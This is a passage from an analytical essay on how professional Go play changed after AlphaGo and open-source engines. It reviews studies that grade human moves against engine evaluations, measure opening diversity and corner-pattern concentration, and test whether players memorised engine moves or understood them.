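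Lee's own account fits this. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee's memoir says that he meant the move to make the computer miscalculate and would not have played it against a human. He felt that he had cheated, and played the fifth game without such tricks. Alone and during a game, Lee had correctly judged where this program was likely to go wrong. Within a day, commentators had found a better reply than AlphaGo's. For this one position, people had reached the most demanding level of understanding and could tell that the engine was wrong.

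This was a weakness of one early program, and DeepMind's team said after the game that they had come to Seoul partly to find such weaknesses. Later programs have had the same type of weakness. KataGo's developer says that professionals can still occasionally calculate better than top engines in sharp tactical fights, though they never outplay them by accumulating small advantages over a whole game.

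### Moves with reasons and moves with numbers

Some surprising moves need almost no explanation once played. None of the commentators foresaw AlphaGo's move 40, a jump, in the fifth game against Lee, but Fan reports in *Challenge Match* that everyone agreed it was right as soon as they saw it. It loosely connected White's groups on the left and right, limited Black's prospects at the top and began to surround the centre. AlphaGo's move 54 in its first game against Ke shocked him, but by the end of the day he had worked out that it was good.

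People accepted other moves because of the program's estimated win rate. Later in the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed its own group, just when live commentators had found a way to put Black in trouble. It looked like a blunder. Fan checked the program's data, saw that the win rate had hardly changed, and concluded that White was not behind. An attack in the corner, which the dead stones made possible, later provided a reason for the exchange. Even so, Fan thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game.

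DeepMind's account of another game relies on both a Go idea and AlphaGo's evaluation. AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which according to a Go proverb brings "only defeat", and received four points of territory. DeepMind says the stones kept White's groups apart, so that Black could wear down White's influence from both sides. This is a real Go idea, but the evidence that it justified the moves is AlphaGo's evaluation and its eventual advantage, so a player who learned only the idea would not know when to ignore the proverb.

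Players seem to find it easiest to explain a move when its benefits are close enough to calculate, as with the omitted exchanges in the 3-3 invasion. When the benefits are spread over the whole board and the next hundred moves, players often have little except the program's numerical evaluation. *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that Lee compared learning from AI to looking at an answer sheet.

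After DeepMind released its larger collection of self-play games in May 2017, Redmond tried to supply the missing explanations. He studied the games for four months and published a video commentary every week. He told Nextgov that people learn Go through stories about what each side is trying to do, and that finding stories for AlphaGo's moves was among the hardest parts of the job. He said most of the players he knew of "just sort of give up" when they try to make sense of one opening move in the first game.

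## Did professionals play better after AlphaGo, and how soon?

Game results can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because one player wins and one loses however well both play. Researchers have therefore used a strong engine to grade moves from before and after AlphaGo's victory. Minkyu Shin's team and Sukwoong Choi's team both found that professionals' early moves got clearly better from 2017 onward, but the teams date the change about eight months apart. That difference is relevant to whether players could learn from AlphaGo's moves alone or needed an engine to consult.

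### How to grade a move

Both teams compare a player's move with the one the engine would have chosen in the same position. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* defines decision quality as

$$\text{decision quality} = 100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

Here $W_{\text{engine}}$ is the player's win rate after the engine's preferred move, and $W_{\text{human}}$ is the win rate after the move the player chose. The same engine estimates both. If the engine's move gives a 54 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 51.5 percent, the player has lost 2.5 percentage points and the decision quality is 97.5. A player who plays the engine's move scores 100. The other studies report only the loss, so in those studies a smaller number means better play.

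Shin and colleagues checked in two ways whether this loss is related to how well someone plays. In one, covering almost a million moves by Korean professionals, winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88. Winners lost less, as expected, but the difference is small compared with how much losses vary from move to move.

The other check used an online tournament game from September 2020 in which a 13-year-old professional secretly consulted an engine. She admitted it two months later. Over her first 50 moves in that game she lost an average of 1.02 points per move, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. Engine help during play was therefore worth about 1.3 points per move to one young professional, which gives a rough yardstick for the results below.

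### Sixty-six flat years

The longest record comes from the study that introduced decision quality. Its researchers used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move they simulated 10,000 game patterns, or 58 billion in all. They estimated how much better or worse players did each year, allowing for lasting differences between individuals.

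The quality of professional play was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and rose sharply after the events of 2016 and 2017. The researchers had expected steady progress. Familiar moves were on average 0.60 points better after superhuman engines appeared than before.

The flat line is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems. The method gives each player a personal baseline, so it mostly measures whether people improved during their careers. If each generation had started out better than the last and then stayed at the same level, the baselines would have risen but the yearly line would still be flat. The study also did not grade moves after the 60th, so players may have become better at fighting or the endgame without affecting the results. The personal baselines make the rise after 2016 more impressive, since it includes established players who had improved little until then.

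The essayist Henrik Karlsson concludes from this that people can perform far below what is possible, even in highly competitive fields. That seems right for the first 60 moves of a Go game. Professionals had strong incentives to find better openings, yet many still improved soon after engines arrived.

### How much did novelty matter?

The title of the 2023 study attributes the improvement to novelty. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not already in their database and subtracted its move number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 12 would score 48. This score tends to fall over the decades because a growing database leaves fewer early sequences untried. It jumped after 2016 and 2017, as players began to leave known sequences sooner.

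Professionals' novel moves also improved more than their other moves after superhuman engines appeared, by 1.11 points compared with 0.60. Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before the engines, and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

This is a striking change, but it can't directly explain much of the overall improvement. Each game has only one such move, so novel moves make up about one in 60 of the moves graded. Even with their larger gain, they account for only about 3 percent of the total rise. Leaving known sequences early might have helped indirectly, by leading to positions where players chose better moves later, but the analysis does not test this. The researchers leave open whether engines improved play by leading players to choose more novel moves.

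Some of the gain could come from memorising engine moves, although moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too. Early novelty can also coexist with less variety overall. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The dual edges of AI* that overall variety had declined, based on games played between 2003 and 2021.

### Watching AlphaGo and consulting Leela Zero

The two earlier studies by Shin's team cover fewer years but include the whole game. The team used Leela Zero to grade 1.36 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The average move lost 3.5 points, but the median loss was only 1.7, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the total loss.

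The researchers split the games into three periods. In the first, which ended in March 2016, players could learn only from each other. In the second, they could also study AlphaGo's moves. The third began in October 2017, when Leela Zero gave them an engine's evaluations as well.

In all three periods, losses were small in the opening, peaked in the middlegame and then fell. They were only slightly lower between AlphaGo and Leela Zero than before AlphaGo. After Leela Zero they were clearly lower, but only for each player's first 50 moves. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) counts each player's moves separately, so this improvement covers roughly the first 100 moves of a game. From each player's 51st move on, the loss curves for the periods before AlphaGo and after Leela Zero overlap.

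The team concluded that professionals improved after they could observe an engine's "reasoning processes", and not when they could observe only its moves. The phrase "reasoning processes" overstates what they could observe, since Leela Zero gives no reasons for its moves.

To test the conclusion, the researchers used South Korea's military service, which requires men to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in the military could play in at most one tournament a month, spent most of their time on base, and lacked the time and the powerful computer they needed to study with engines. The researchers compared players who were serving when engines became available, and so had no access for at least six months, with players who were free to use them.

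After Leela Zero's release, players with access reduced their average loss by 0.28 points per move more than the soldiers did. When only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference was 0.08 points and not statistically significant. The team also compared soldiers with other players in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee, to check whether military service itself harms play, and found no significant difference.

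This is good evidence that soldiers missed something useful after October 2017, but weaker evidence that players learned nothing from AlphaGo's moves alone. The 95 percent confidence interval for the earlier period runs from a gain of about 0.34 points to a loss of about 0.18. That range includes the 0.28-point gain found later, so the data cannot rule out that players with access learned about as much in the earlier period.

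Soldiers were also cut off from other professionals. New openings were spreading quickly after 2017, and a player on a military base missed the study sessions and most of the tournaments where they came up. The comparison with 2015 does not correct for this, because there were fewer new openings to miss that year. Some of the 0.28 points could therefore come from contact with colleagues who used engines.

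Even if access to Leela Zero caused the whole gain, seeing its analysis is only one possible reason. Players could also explore positions from their own games, practise against a very strong opponent, and get immediate feedback on an idea. With AlphaGo, they had only the positions that came up in its games. Isolating the effect of the analysis would require comparing players who had the full display with players whose engine showed only its chosen move for any position they entered. Neither team's data include this comparison.

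Shin Jinseo, then the world's top-ranked player, said that studying win rates for each move had become "the new way I learn". In an interview that Choi's team quotes, he added that the old practice of replaying games with colleagues to find the mistakes had become almost meaningless. This suggests professionals valued the win rates, but it doesn't show whether they used them to work out the reasons behind moves or to train their intuition on many more examples.

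### Did the improvement begin earlier in 2017?

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) dates the change to February 2017, when an existing program called Leela, a forerunner of Leela Zero, received an update based on AlphaGo's methods. The researchers used a May 2020 version of Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves, 15 by each player, of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. This gave them 749,190 moves by 1,241 players from several countries.

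Before the update, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards they lost 0.76 points less per move, a reduction of about 30 percent. Over 15 moves, a player's total loss fell from about 37 points to about 26. Games did not become lopsided, because the opponent was making similar mistakes and improving similarly.

The improvement was gradual. When the researchers allowed the gain to grow over time, their estimates implied an improvement of about 0.2 points in the spring of 2017 and about 1.3 by the end of 2019. They found almost no progress in the two years before the update, and the weekly averages began to rise immediately after it.

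This does not necessarily contradict Shin's team. The Choi team's estimates put the average gain between February and October 2017 at only about a quarter of a point. Shin's second period lasted 19 months, 11 of them before Leela's update. Over the whole period, such a gain would lower the average loss by at most a tenth of a point, and by less if it was confined to the first few moves. A change that small would be hard to see in the graphs from Shin's team.

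The cause of the early gain is harder to establish. Choi's team credits Leela, but Master had played its 60 online games the month before Leela's release. Professionals soon began copying Master's early 3-3 invasion, and by the end of May they also had AlphaGo's games against Ke Jie and the first of its self-play games. Studying these games could have improved professionals' first 30 moves without anyone consulting an engine.

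It is also unclear how much Leela could teach the best players at that point. In an earlier version of the same study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) write both that the updated program played "at least as well as the best human player" and that it outperformed that player. The later version calls it far superior. But ELF OpenGo, which its developers describe as the first open-source program with clearly superhuman play, did not appear until 2018.

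So watching AlphaGo probably contributed to the immediate rise in 2017, contrary to the Shin team's conclusion. The larger gains of 2018 and 2019 are harder to explain that way, because DeepMind had retired the program by then, while engines that players could run themselves kept getting stronger.

Choi's team found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older program rated below 2,000 on a scale where the best humans were around 3,800. They therefore ruled out the simpler explanation that any computer opponent helps by providing extra practice. Professionals seem to have needed a program that was good enough to correct them.

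### Which players gained most

Neither team knew how much each player used an engine, so Choi's team compared groups that were likely to differ in how much they used them. If the comparison group also used engines, but less, this method would understate the effect of using them.

Players who were under 27 in February 2017 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players, although the two groups had been about equal before. With players split into three age groups, the youngest gained 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle group gained 0.25 points more. Younger players also chose Leela Zero's top move more often, by about half a move per player in the first 30 moves of a game. Older players improved too, but games between two young players showed the largest gains.

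The researchers suggest that younger professionals are more willing to trust engines and better at using them. Younger people may also learn faster, or have more hours to study and fewer habits to undo. Comparing players by age isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Comparing countries avoids some of these problems but brings others. AlphaGo played its matches in South Korea and China, and searches for its name were far less common in Japan. One expert told the researchers that Japanese players regard Go as an art, which may have slowed their adoption of engines. In the 2021 version of the study, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points per move more than Japanese players. The two groups had similar results before 2017. Public search interest is a crude guide to how professionals train, and countries may differ in other ways, such as how their national teams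 share new ideas. Still, players from the countries that paid more attention to AlphaGo improved more, as we would expect if engines caused the improvement.

Players at every skill level improved. The top tenth reduced their losses by as much as 45 percent and the bottom fifth by as much as 49 percent, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. The result for the top tenth matters most for the event-horizon argument, because even the strongest players still had a great deal to learn from engines and were able to learn it.

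Better moves also seem to have affected who won. Players in the younger group won 53.1 percent of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. The researchers estimate that better opening moves explain about 19 percent of the younger group's additional advantage. Much of the rest could come from later moves, or from teenagers approaching their best years while older players passed theirs.

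### From AlphaGo's win to better play

| Date | New material for players | Change in human moves |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo's games with Lee Sedol | Little or none |
| January and February 2017 | Master's games, then Leela's update | First 30 moves begin to improve, according to Choi and colleagues |
| October 2017 | Leela Zero | Clear gains follow in each player's first 50 moves, according to Shin and colleagues |
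| 2018 and 2019 | Stronger engines, including ELF OpenGo | Gains in the opening continue to grow |

The first measurable improvement therefore came about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. Clear gains over a longer stretch of the game took at least a year and a half. For much of that time, players had only a few dozen AlphaGo games to study. Once they had many more games and an engine of their own, their opening play began to improve within months.

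AI tools continued to spread well after Leela Zero's release. In February 2019, Facebook AI Research (2019) released a Windows version of ELF OpenGo to make it easier to use for training, along with the engine's analysis of 87,000 professional games. Some of the later improvement may reflect easier access to strong engines, as well as the time players needed to absorb new ideas.

These figures give a rough value for $r$, the share of the gap that people close each year in the model of lags and ceilings. For the first 30 moves, professionals closed about half of the gap to a fixed version of Leela Zero in a little under three years, or between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining gap each year. At that rate, people would lag about four or five years behind steadily improving machines, but the lag would not keep growing. The estimate applies only to the opening, and the data end in 2019.

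Progress was much slower later in the game. When Choi's team measured the first 180 moves instead of the first 30, younger players' extra improvement shrank from 0.20 points per move to 0.05. This implies that their advantage from move 31 to move 180 was about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of what it was in the opening.

The 2021 version of their study offers a simple reason for slow progress in the middlegame. A professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine will see similar openings many times but each middlegame position only once. The slow progress could also reflect a limit on human ability, or strategies that have no short explanation, and any of the three would produce roughly the pattern seen by 2020.

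### What could distort the results

Changes in the middlegame are harder to detect than changes in the opening, because the same mistake lowers a player's win rate more in a close game than in a decided one. If players now make fewer early errors, more of their games will still be close at move 100, and the same middlegame mistakes will produce larger drops in win rate. Players could then have improved in the middlegame without reducing their measured loss of win rate. Shin's team also notes that its version of Leela Zero assumed the komi used under Chinese rules, which made its evaluations of moves inaccurate late in games played under other rules.

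The positions may have become harder. Cerioli and colleagues found that groups in professional games depended on each other more after 2016 than before, so that a single move could affect several parts of the board. If players kept their losses steady in more complicated positions, they had probably become more skilful. However, this change in style began around 2008, long before AlphaGo, and the researchers suggest that early Go programs may have started it. The evidence for the change comes from only about 150 games for each four-year period.

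Engines reached most professionals at about the same time and left no group completely unaffected, so other developments could also have contributed to the improvement after 2016. The comparisons by age, country and military service make it unlikely that engines had no effect, but they don't show how much of the improvement engines caused. Cheating may have distorted the results of the study that runs to 2021, because the pandemic moved some tournaments online. It can't explain the main result, which was already visible in games played before 2020.

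Another concern is that researchers use engines to judge players who train with engines. Players who copy an engine's choices will score higher even where those choices make no difference to the result. Using a second engine helps only a little, because KataGo and Leela Zero both learned by methods based on AlphaGo Zero and may favour the same moves. The measure also penalises moves that work only against fallible opponents. Lee's wedge against AlphaGo could lose points, though it led to his only win of the match.

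Shared tastes might explain differences of a few tenths of a point, but probably not the decline in serious mistakes. Choi's team counted a move as an error if it left the player's winning chances at least 10 points lower than after their previous move. The number of these errors fell by about a third after February 2017, and the largest drop in a game shrank by about a fifth.

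## How much did opening play change?

Professionals chose better opening moves from 2017 onward, but better moves can be small corrections to familiar openings or parts of entirely new ones. If AI strategies had been alien to people, players would probably have had to abandon much of their opening theory. Beheim looked for such a break in 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. He found a short burst of change in the first moves but no new families of openings. Corner sequences, which he did not study separately, changed much more.

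### Why two moves can stand for an opening

Beheim's main measures use only Black's first move and White's reply. If we treat rotations and reflections of the board as the same, there are 16,902 ways to play those two moves. Only 256 of them appear in the collection, and the eight most common account for 90 percent of the games.

To check how much the first two moves reveal, Beheim took 6,000 games at random and compared their first 50 moves. He used edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. For example, the distance between A, B, C, D and A, B, D, E is two, because we can delete C and add E. He then drew a map with similar games close together. Games with the same first two moves mostly fell in the same region, and the third move split the regions into smaller clusters.

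The rules don't require this, but players have settled on conventional ways to continue from each start, so the first two moves are a reasonable label for the general plan of a game. They are a poorer guide to joseki. Edit distance compares points on the board, so the same corner sequence counts as a different set of moves when players use it in another corner. Professionals could therefore all adopt a new joseki without creating a new cluster on the map.

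### Diversity and divergence

Opening diversity is the effective number of openings in use. If $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening $i$, then

$$\text{diversity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If players use four openings equally often, the diversity is exactly 4. If they still use all four but play one in 70 percent of games and the others in 10 percent each, the diversity falls to about 2.6. The diversity for the whole collection is 11.1.

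Diversity does not show whether players have switched from one favourite to another, so Beheim also measured how far each year's openings differ from the previous year's. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of opening $i$ in the two years, and let $m_i$ be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

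With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical years to 1 for years with no opening in common. If opening A accounts for 70 percent of games in the first year and opening B for 70 percent in the second, with the other three openings at 10 percent each in both years, diversity stays at 2.6 but the divergence is about 0.37. If the shares stay the same in the third year, the divergence between the second and third years is 0.

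A larger collection of games contains more rare openings, and more than half of Beheim's games date from after 2007. He therefore drew 100 games at random from each period, calculated both measures, and averaged the results of 100 such draws. Two random samples of 100 games will differ slightly even if play hasn't changed, so this method is better at detecting large changes than small ones.

### A spike in 2018

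Opening diversity was high in the early 1980s. Around 1985, one opening became very popular and displaced many rarer ones. In this opening, Black takes a 4-4 point and White takes the 4-4 point in a neighbouring corner. Diversity fell to a low in 1996 and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

Divergence rose moderately around 2015 and 2016. AlphaGo can't have caused much of any rise in 2015, because almost nobody outside DeepMind had seen its games. A clearer sign of machine influence is the sharp spike in 2018, soon after professionals got their own engines. Divergence then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Divergence in moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern.

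Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived. That fairly describes the pace of change, but it could easily suggest that players returned to their old openings. Divergence compares each year only with the one before, so it would also return to its old level if players had switched openings and then stayed with their new choice, as in the example.

His stronger evidence is that the main families of openings stayed the same. He drew the common sequences of each era as branching trees seven moves deep and found no major new branch after AlphaGo. A few rare branches came back, such as White answering a 4-4 stone by taking the 3-3 point in the opposite corner. On the map of the first 50 moves, existing clusters expanded somewhat, but no new ones appeared.

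### The larger upheaval of the 1930s

Human players had changed the opening more drastically without help from machines. For centuries, Japanese players commonly began with stones on 3-4 points in neighbouring corners. In the early 1930s, young professionals led by Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically different starts, which historians call the New Openings. In a game against the master Honinbo Shusai that began in October 1933, Go Seigen opened on the 3-3 point. In one period between 1868 and 1945, diversity reached 25.7, more than twice the figure for the whole collection.

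Most of these experiments disappeared after the Second World War, but a handful became standard. The rules also contributed to this change when komi became standard in the early 1950s. White no longer had to play so aggressively to catch up, and Black had to play less defensively.

The figures for the 1930s and 2018 are not quite comparable. Beheim grouped games from before 1950 into periods of at least five years, so the divergence figures for the 1930s reflect five years of change and those for 2018 only one. Pooling five years can also raise diversity, because an opening that was fashionable for a single season still counts. But these differences don't affect the finding about families. Unlike players after AlphaGo, players in the 1930s moved into parts of the map that earlier games had left empty.

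*Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior* (Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath, 2014) analyzes 31,137 professional games. It traces the modern popularity of the 4-4 point to Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese professional who began winning with it in 1968. By 1977, Black opened there in 78 percent of games. White players then invented new replies, the opening's results worsened, and its popularity fell before peaking again at 82 percent in 1996.

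The three researchers found that professionals' choices depended on both their own experience and what other players were doing, and that the average player gave the two about equal weight. If the 4-4 point appeared in 60 percent of recent games instead of 50 percent, an average player's chance of using it rose from 53 to 59 percent. Professionals were therefore already used to adopting openings that did well for others, and could adopt a machine's openings in the same way.

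### Did people and machines converge?

In 2016, after AlphaGo's victory, the data journalist Oliver Roeder asked whether "humans just aren't very good at Go to begin with". Self-taught engines can be used to test this. If human opening theory had been a historical accident, such an engine would probably have played other openings, and professionals would have had to relearn the opening from scratch.

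Beheim argues instead that players kept their main families of openings even after they could check them with superhuman engines. He concludes that centuries of human play and a few days of machine training had produced much the same openings. He sees a parallel in chess, where DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero also came to regularly play many of the openings that people use.

This conclusion goes beyond Beheim's data. He removed every game with an engine player from the collection, so he never measured how similar human and machine openings are. He inferred the similarity from the stability of human play, which could also result from habit. The similarity of human and machine play after 2016 doesn't confirm his conclusion either, because by then people were copying machines. Testing it requires comparing the openings people played before AlphaGo with those engines developed without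 human examples.

Other evidence supports a broad convergence between human and machine play. In *The number of unique standard positions in go after four moves*, Bloemen, a contributor to the forum of the Go4Go game database, observes that both people and self-taught engines usually begin by taking empty corners at the 4-4 or 3-4 point. Facebook AI Research used ELF OpenGo, which had learned only from its own games, to analyse professional games from 1700 to 2018. Human moves tended to match the engine's more often over time, so professionals were moving toward machine play long before strong machines existed. Since measured decision quality stayed flat from 1950 to 2016, much of this progress probably came either before 1950 or from stronger new generations, whose gains that measurement would miss.

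Agreeing with engines on the first two moves is a modest achievement, because players who start in the corners have only a few sensible points to choose from. Professionals were already choosing these points before 2017, yet the rest of their opening moves were still much weaker than the engines' choices.

AlphaGo Zero discovered human corner sequences during training but later departed from at least one of them. Silver and colleagues date its discovery of each human joseki by the first appearance, but a single appearance among millions of games is weak evidence that the program favoured a sequence. Their record of the sequences it played most often is more informative. After 10 hours of training, the most common corner sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was a 3-3 invasion that human professionals also used. The program later found a variation that it preferred.

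Facebook's engine also levelled off at predicting professionals' moves in the first tenth of its training, but its play kept getting stronger. Both programs seem to have learned something like human knowledge of the game and then gone beyond it.

The answer to Roeder therefore depends on which part of the opening you look at. People had found good places to begin without help from machines, but they were much worse at choosing what to play next.

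### Fewer patterns in the corners

In *The dual edges of AI*, published in PNAS Nexus, Choi and colleagues studied more than two moves of the opening. From nearly 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021, they recorded the first eight moves in a corner when the two players alternated there. They used only the first corner where a fight developed, because stones already on the board influence play in later corners. This left 52,507 games. They then compared the patterns before and after the improved Leela was released in February 2017.

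| Measure of corner patterns | Before February 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that became most common | About 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all patterns. Dividing 1 by the index gives another effective number of patterns, which counts common patterns more heavily than Beheim's measure does. By that calculation, variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally common patterns to 20.

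One very popular pattern accounts for much of that change. Its 18.7 percent share of games alone adds 0.035 to the index, which is more than two thirds of the later total if both figures come from the same year. Play also narrowed beyond that pattern, as the other three in the top four together made up about 18 percent of games, more than the whole top four did before.

Four of the five most common patterns after Leela's release had been rare before it. By the engine's estimates, the new patterns also kept the two players' chances closer to even, as a joseki should. So professionals had replaced many of their corner sequences, although the same period looks like a brief disturbance in Beheim's figures. The early 3-3 invasion shows how both can be true. It usually starts after both players have taken their first corners, so a game with the new invasion and a game with an old joseki can have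 the same first two moves.

*Standing on the Shoulders of AI*, an earlier version of the study, found a significant change in both professionals' first move and their first invasion in each quarter of the board. This suggests that professionals changed even their simplest choices in a corner, as well as the sequences that followed.

The strongest players changed their openings most. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 percent of the patterns that players in the top tenth started that year, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten patterns made up about 4 and 2.5 percent, respectively. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better able to work out why an engine's move is good and how to follow it up. They may be right, but frequency of use is not evidence of understanding. Top players may instead spend more time preparing with engines,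 or have more to lose by entering a sequence that their opponent knows to be inferior.

The researchers also found that professionals spent less time on these patterns during games and more on the later stages. We would expect this if the players had studied the patterns at home, whether or not they understood them.

### Did engines cause the loss of variety?

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes that opening diversity was already declining before superhuman engines, and argues that the engines' effect must be separated from the effect of the networks through which players share information. Beheim's data support making this distinction. Diversity was highest when there were about half as many players as today, and it fell as many small groups of players who met regularly gave way to a few large ones. In a large, well-connected community, everyone can quickly learn which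 opening is popular, and the alternatives fall out of use.

This explanation is plausible for the decline in the first two moves between the 1980s and 2012, but less convincing for the corners. The combined share of the four most common corner patterns stayed low and stable for about 15 years, even as internet play and game databases grew, then roughly tripled within a short time. The study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, but the timing and size of the jump make engines the most likely cause. Good connections between players probably helped the new patterns spread faster.

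*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found a similar pattern in online chess, where groups of players who had used more AI feedback played a less varied set of openings.

Variety in the first two moves rose a little, while variety in the corners fell sharply. This may be because engines rate the common first moves almost equally, leaving players free to choose by taste, but rate the ways to continue in a corner more differently. Nobody has tested this explanation on the professional records.

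### More novelty with less variety

The fall in variety is compatible with the earlier finding that professionals began to leave recorded sequences sooner. The concentration index covers a single corner, whereas the novelty measure in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* compares the whole sequence of moves from the start of a game with earlier games.

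A small number of corner patterns can produce a large number of different games. If players choose freely among 20 patterns in each corner, the four corners allow $20^4$, or 160,000, combinations, without counting the different orders in which players could reach them. That is more than the number of games in Beheim's collection. In practice, some patterns fit together badly, but many games can still be new as a whole when every corner is familiar.

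This explains how novelty could stay high, but not why it rose. The switch to new patterns can explain the rise. When a new corner sequence becomes popular, the first games to combine it with each arrangement of the other corners have no match in the database. Even when hundreds of professionals use the same new pattern, many of their games will still count as novel at an early move. If this is the main reason, the effect should fade as those combinations accumulate, much as divergence in the first moves faded after 2018. The novelty study ends in 2021, too early to show whether this happened.

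A player can therefore be more original than before by one measure while the profession as a whole has become more uniform. The loss of variety could matter even if the abandoned patterns were slightly worse. A player who meets an unusual position has fewer recent examples of other approaches to draw on, and if an engine undervalues an older joseki, professionals who no longer play it are less likely to notice.

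### Changes after the opening

In later play, Cerioli and colleagues found that the dependence between groups began to rise around 2008, peaked in the games of 2016 to 2019, and then settled well above its level in the earlier decades. This differs from the brief spike and recovery of the first moves. The dependence measure can show a lasting shift because it measures how people play, while Beheim's divergence measures how fast their play is changing.

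Modern professionals capture more stones than professionals did from 2000 to 2015, and they play slightly more often in contact with the opponent's stones. Measured by the number of captures and the distance between successive moves, professional games have moved closer to engine games over the decades, mainly because of the change in captures. In the middlegame, people seem to have moved toward the engines' style rather than having found it first, although the shift began before superhuman engines existed.

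## Have players understood the new strategies or memorised them?

Professionals now begin many corner fights with the same few patterns, and a player can reproduce a pattern without knowing why it works. Some or all of the improvement since 2017 could therefore come from memorising engine moves. A competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale made this case in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* in September 2025.

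### Learning the board one corner at a time

On this view, strong players mostly play joseki they know by heart in the early game. The blogger makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 of a typical tournament game, and thinks these usually matter less than later decisions. Someone who learned an engine's joseki would therefore score better on early moves without making better decisions.

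A Go board can be new as a whole even when players have memorised the moves in every corner. The corners barely affect each other at first, so players memorise each one separately. In chess, the entire board matters to the next move, so players memorise whole positions, and the first new move can take both players out of what they know. At move 7, one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice Go games reached a position that wasn't in a database of 80,000 games. Through move 36, both players were still playing only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

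The blogger concludes that most professionals may be copying patterns without understanding them well enough to play better once the corners start to affect each other. This disappointed the blogger, who had expected to find that people were improving a little and knows individual players who have clearly learned from engines.

### How late in the game did players improve?

The blogger's case relies on the claim that professionals improved only before move 60. That cutoff is probably too early, because Shin and colleagues found gains over each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game.

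*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* gives the figure of 60 in a footnote as the reason for leaving out the rest of each game. The study counts both players' moves together, so its researchers stopped grading well before the point where the earlier gains ended.

tuesdaybornwhale expected the hard decisions to come after move 60 and was puzzled that professionals lost the most between moves 30 and 60. The two ways of counting also explain this discrepancy, because each player's moves 30 to 60 are roughly moves 60 to 120 on the board.

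Gains that last until move 100 are hard to explain by memorisation alone. Cerioli and colleagues found that groups of stones in professional games depend on each other most between about moves 75 and 100, so some of the improvement seems to have come after players could no longer treat each corner separately.

However, the gains may have been small by then. The researchers who graded the first 60 moves reported later gains for moves 21 to 50, but not for the last ten. Choi's team also found that younger players' extra improvement was much smaller after move 30. These studies used different games and comparisons, so they don't establish an exact limit.

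Shin and colleagues saw no gain after about move 100. They suggest that players may have found middlegame strategies too hard to learn and put even more effort into the earlier stages.

### Five tests against memorisation

The researchers behind the novelty study expected this objection and tested it in five ways.

| What they examined | If players had only memorised engine moves | What they found |
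|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from KataGo's first choice | No improvement | A similar improvement |
| Moves 21 to 60, when almost every position is new | No improvement | Improvement in moves 21 to 50 |
| Replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices | No improvement | Improvement |
| New moves that differ from KataGo's first choice | No rise in novelty | A rise in novelty |
| Novelty after adding 600,000 engine moves to the database | A smaller rise, or none | Almost the same rise |

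The result for moves 21 to 50 does not count against memorisation if players learn corner by corner. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a whole-board position that was not in the database, but the positions in individual corners could still be familiar. In the blogger's practice game, the players kept playing memorised moves for about thirty moves after that point.

Adding engine games to the database does not solve this problem. At 60 moves per game, 600,000 moves would make about 10,000 games. Even a few corner patterns can be combined in far more ways than that, so a professional could play a copied pattern in all four corners and still produce a sequence that appears in none of those games.

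The test of replies does little to distinguish understanding from memorisation, because the first departure usually comes so early. In these records, about 40 percent of professional moves match KataGo's first choice. If that rate applied from the first move and each move were independent, 97 percent of games would contain a departure within four moves. Professionals have met the resulting positions many times. In the researchers' illustration, the reply comes at move 4.

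The improvement in moves that differ from KataGo's first choice is better evidence. It rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players learn the engine's best move and gain nothing elsewhere. But tuesdaybornwhale points out that early positions often have more than ten moves that engines rate almost equally, and that strong players know many of them. A player who replaces a poor joseki move with an engine's third choice will score higher, even though the new move still differs from KataGo's first choice. A move copied from Leela Zero can also differ from KataGo's. The same explanations apply to new moves that differ from KataGo's choice.

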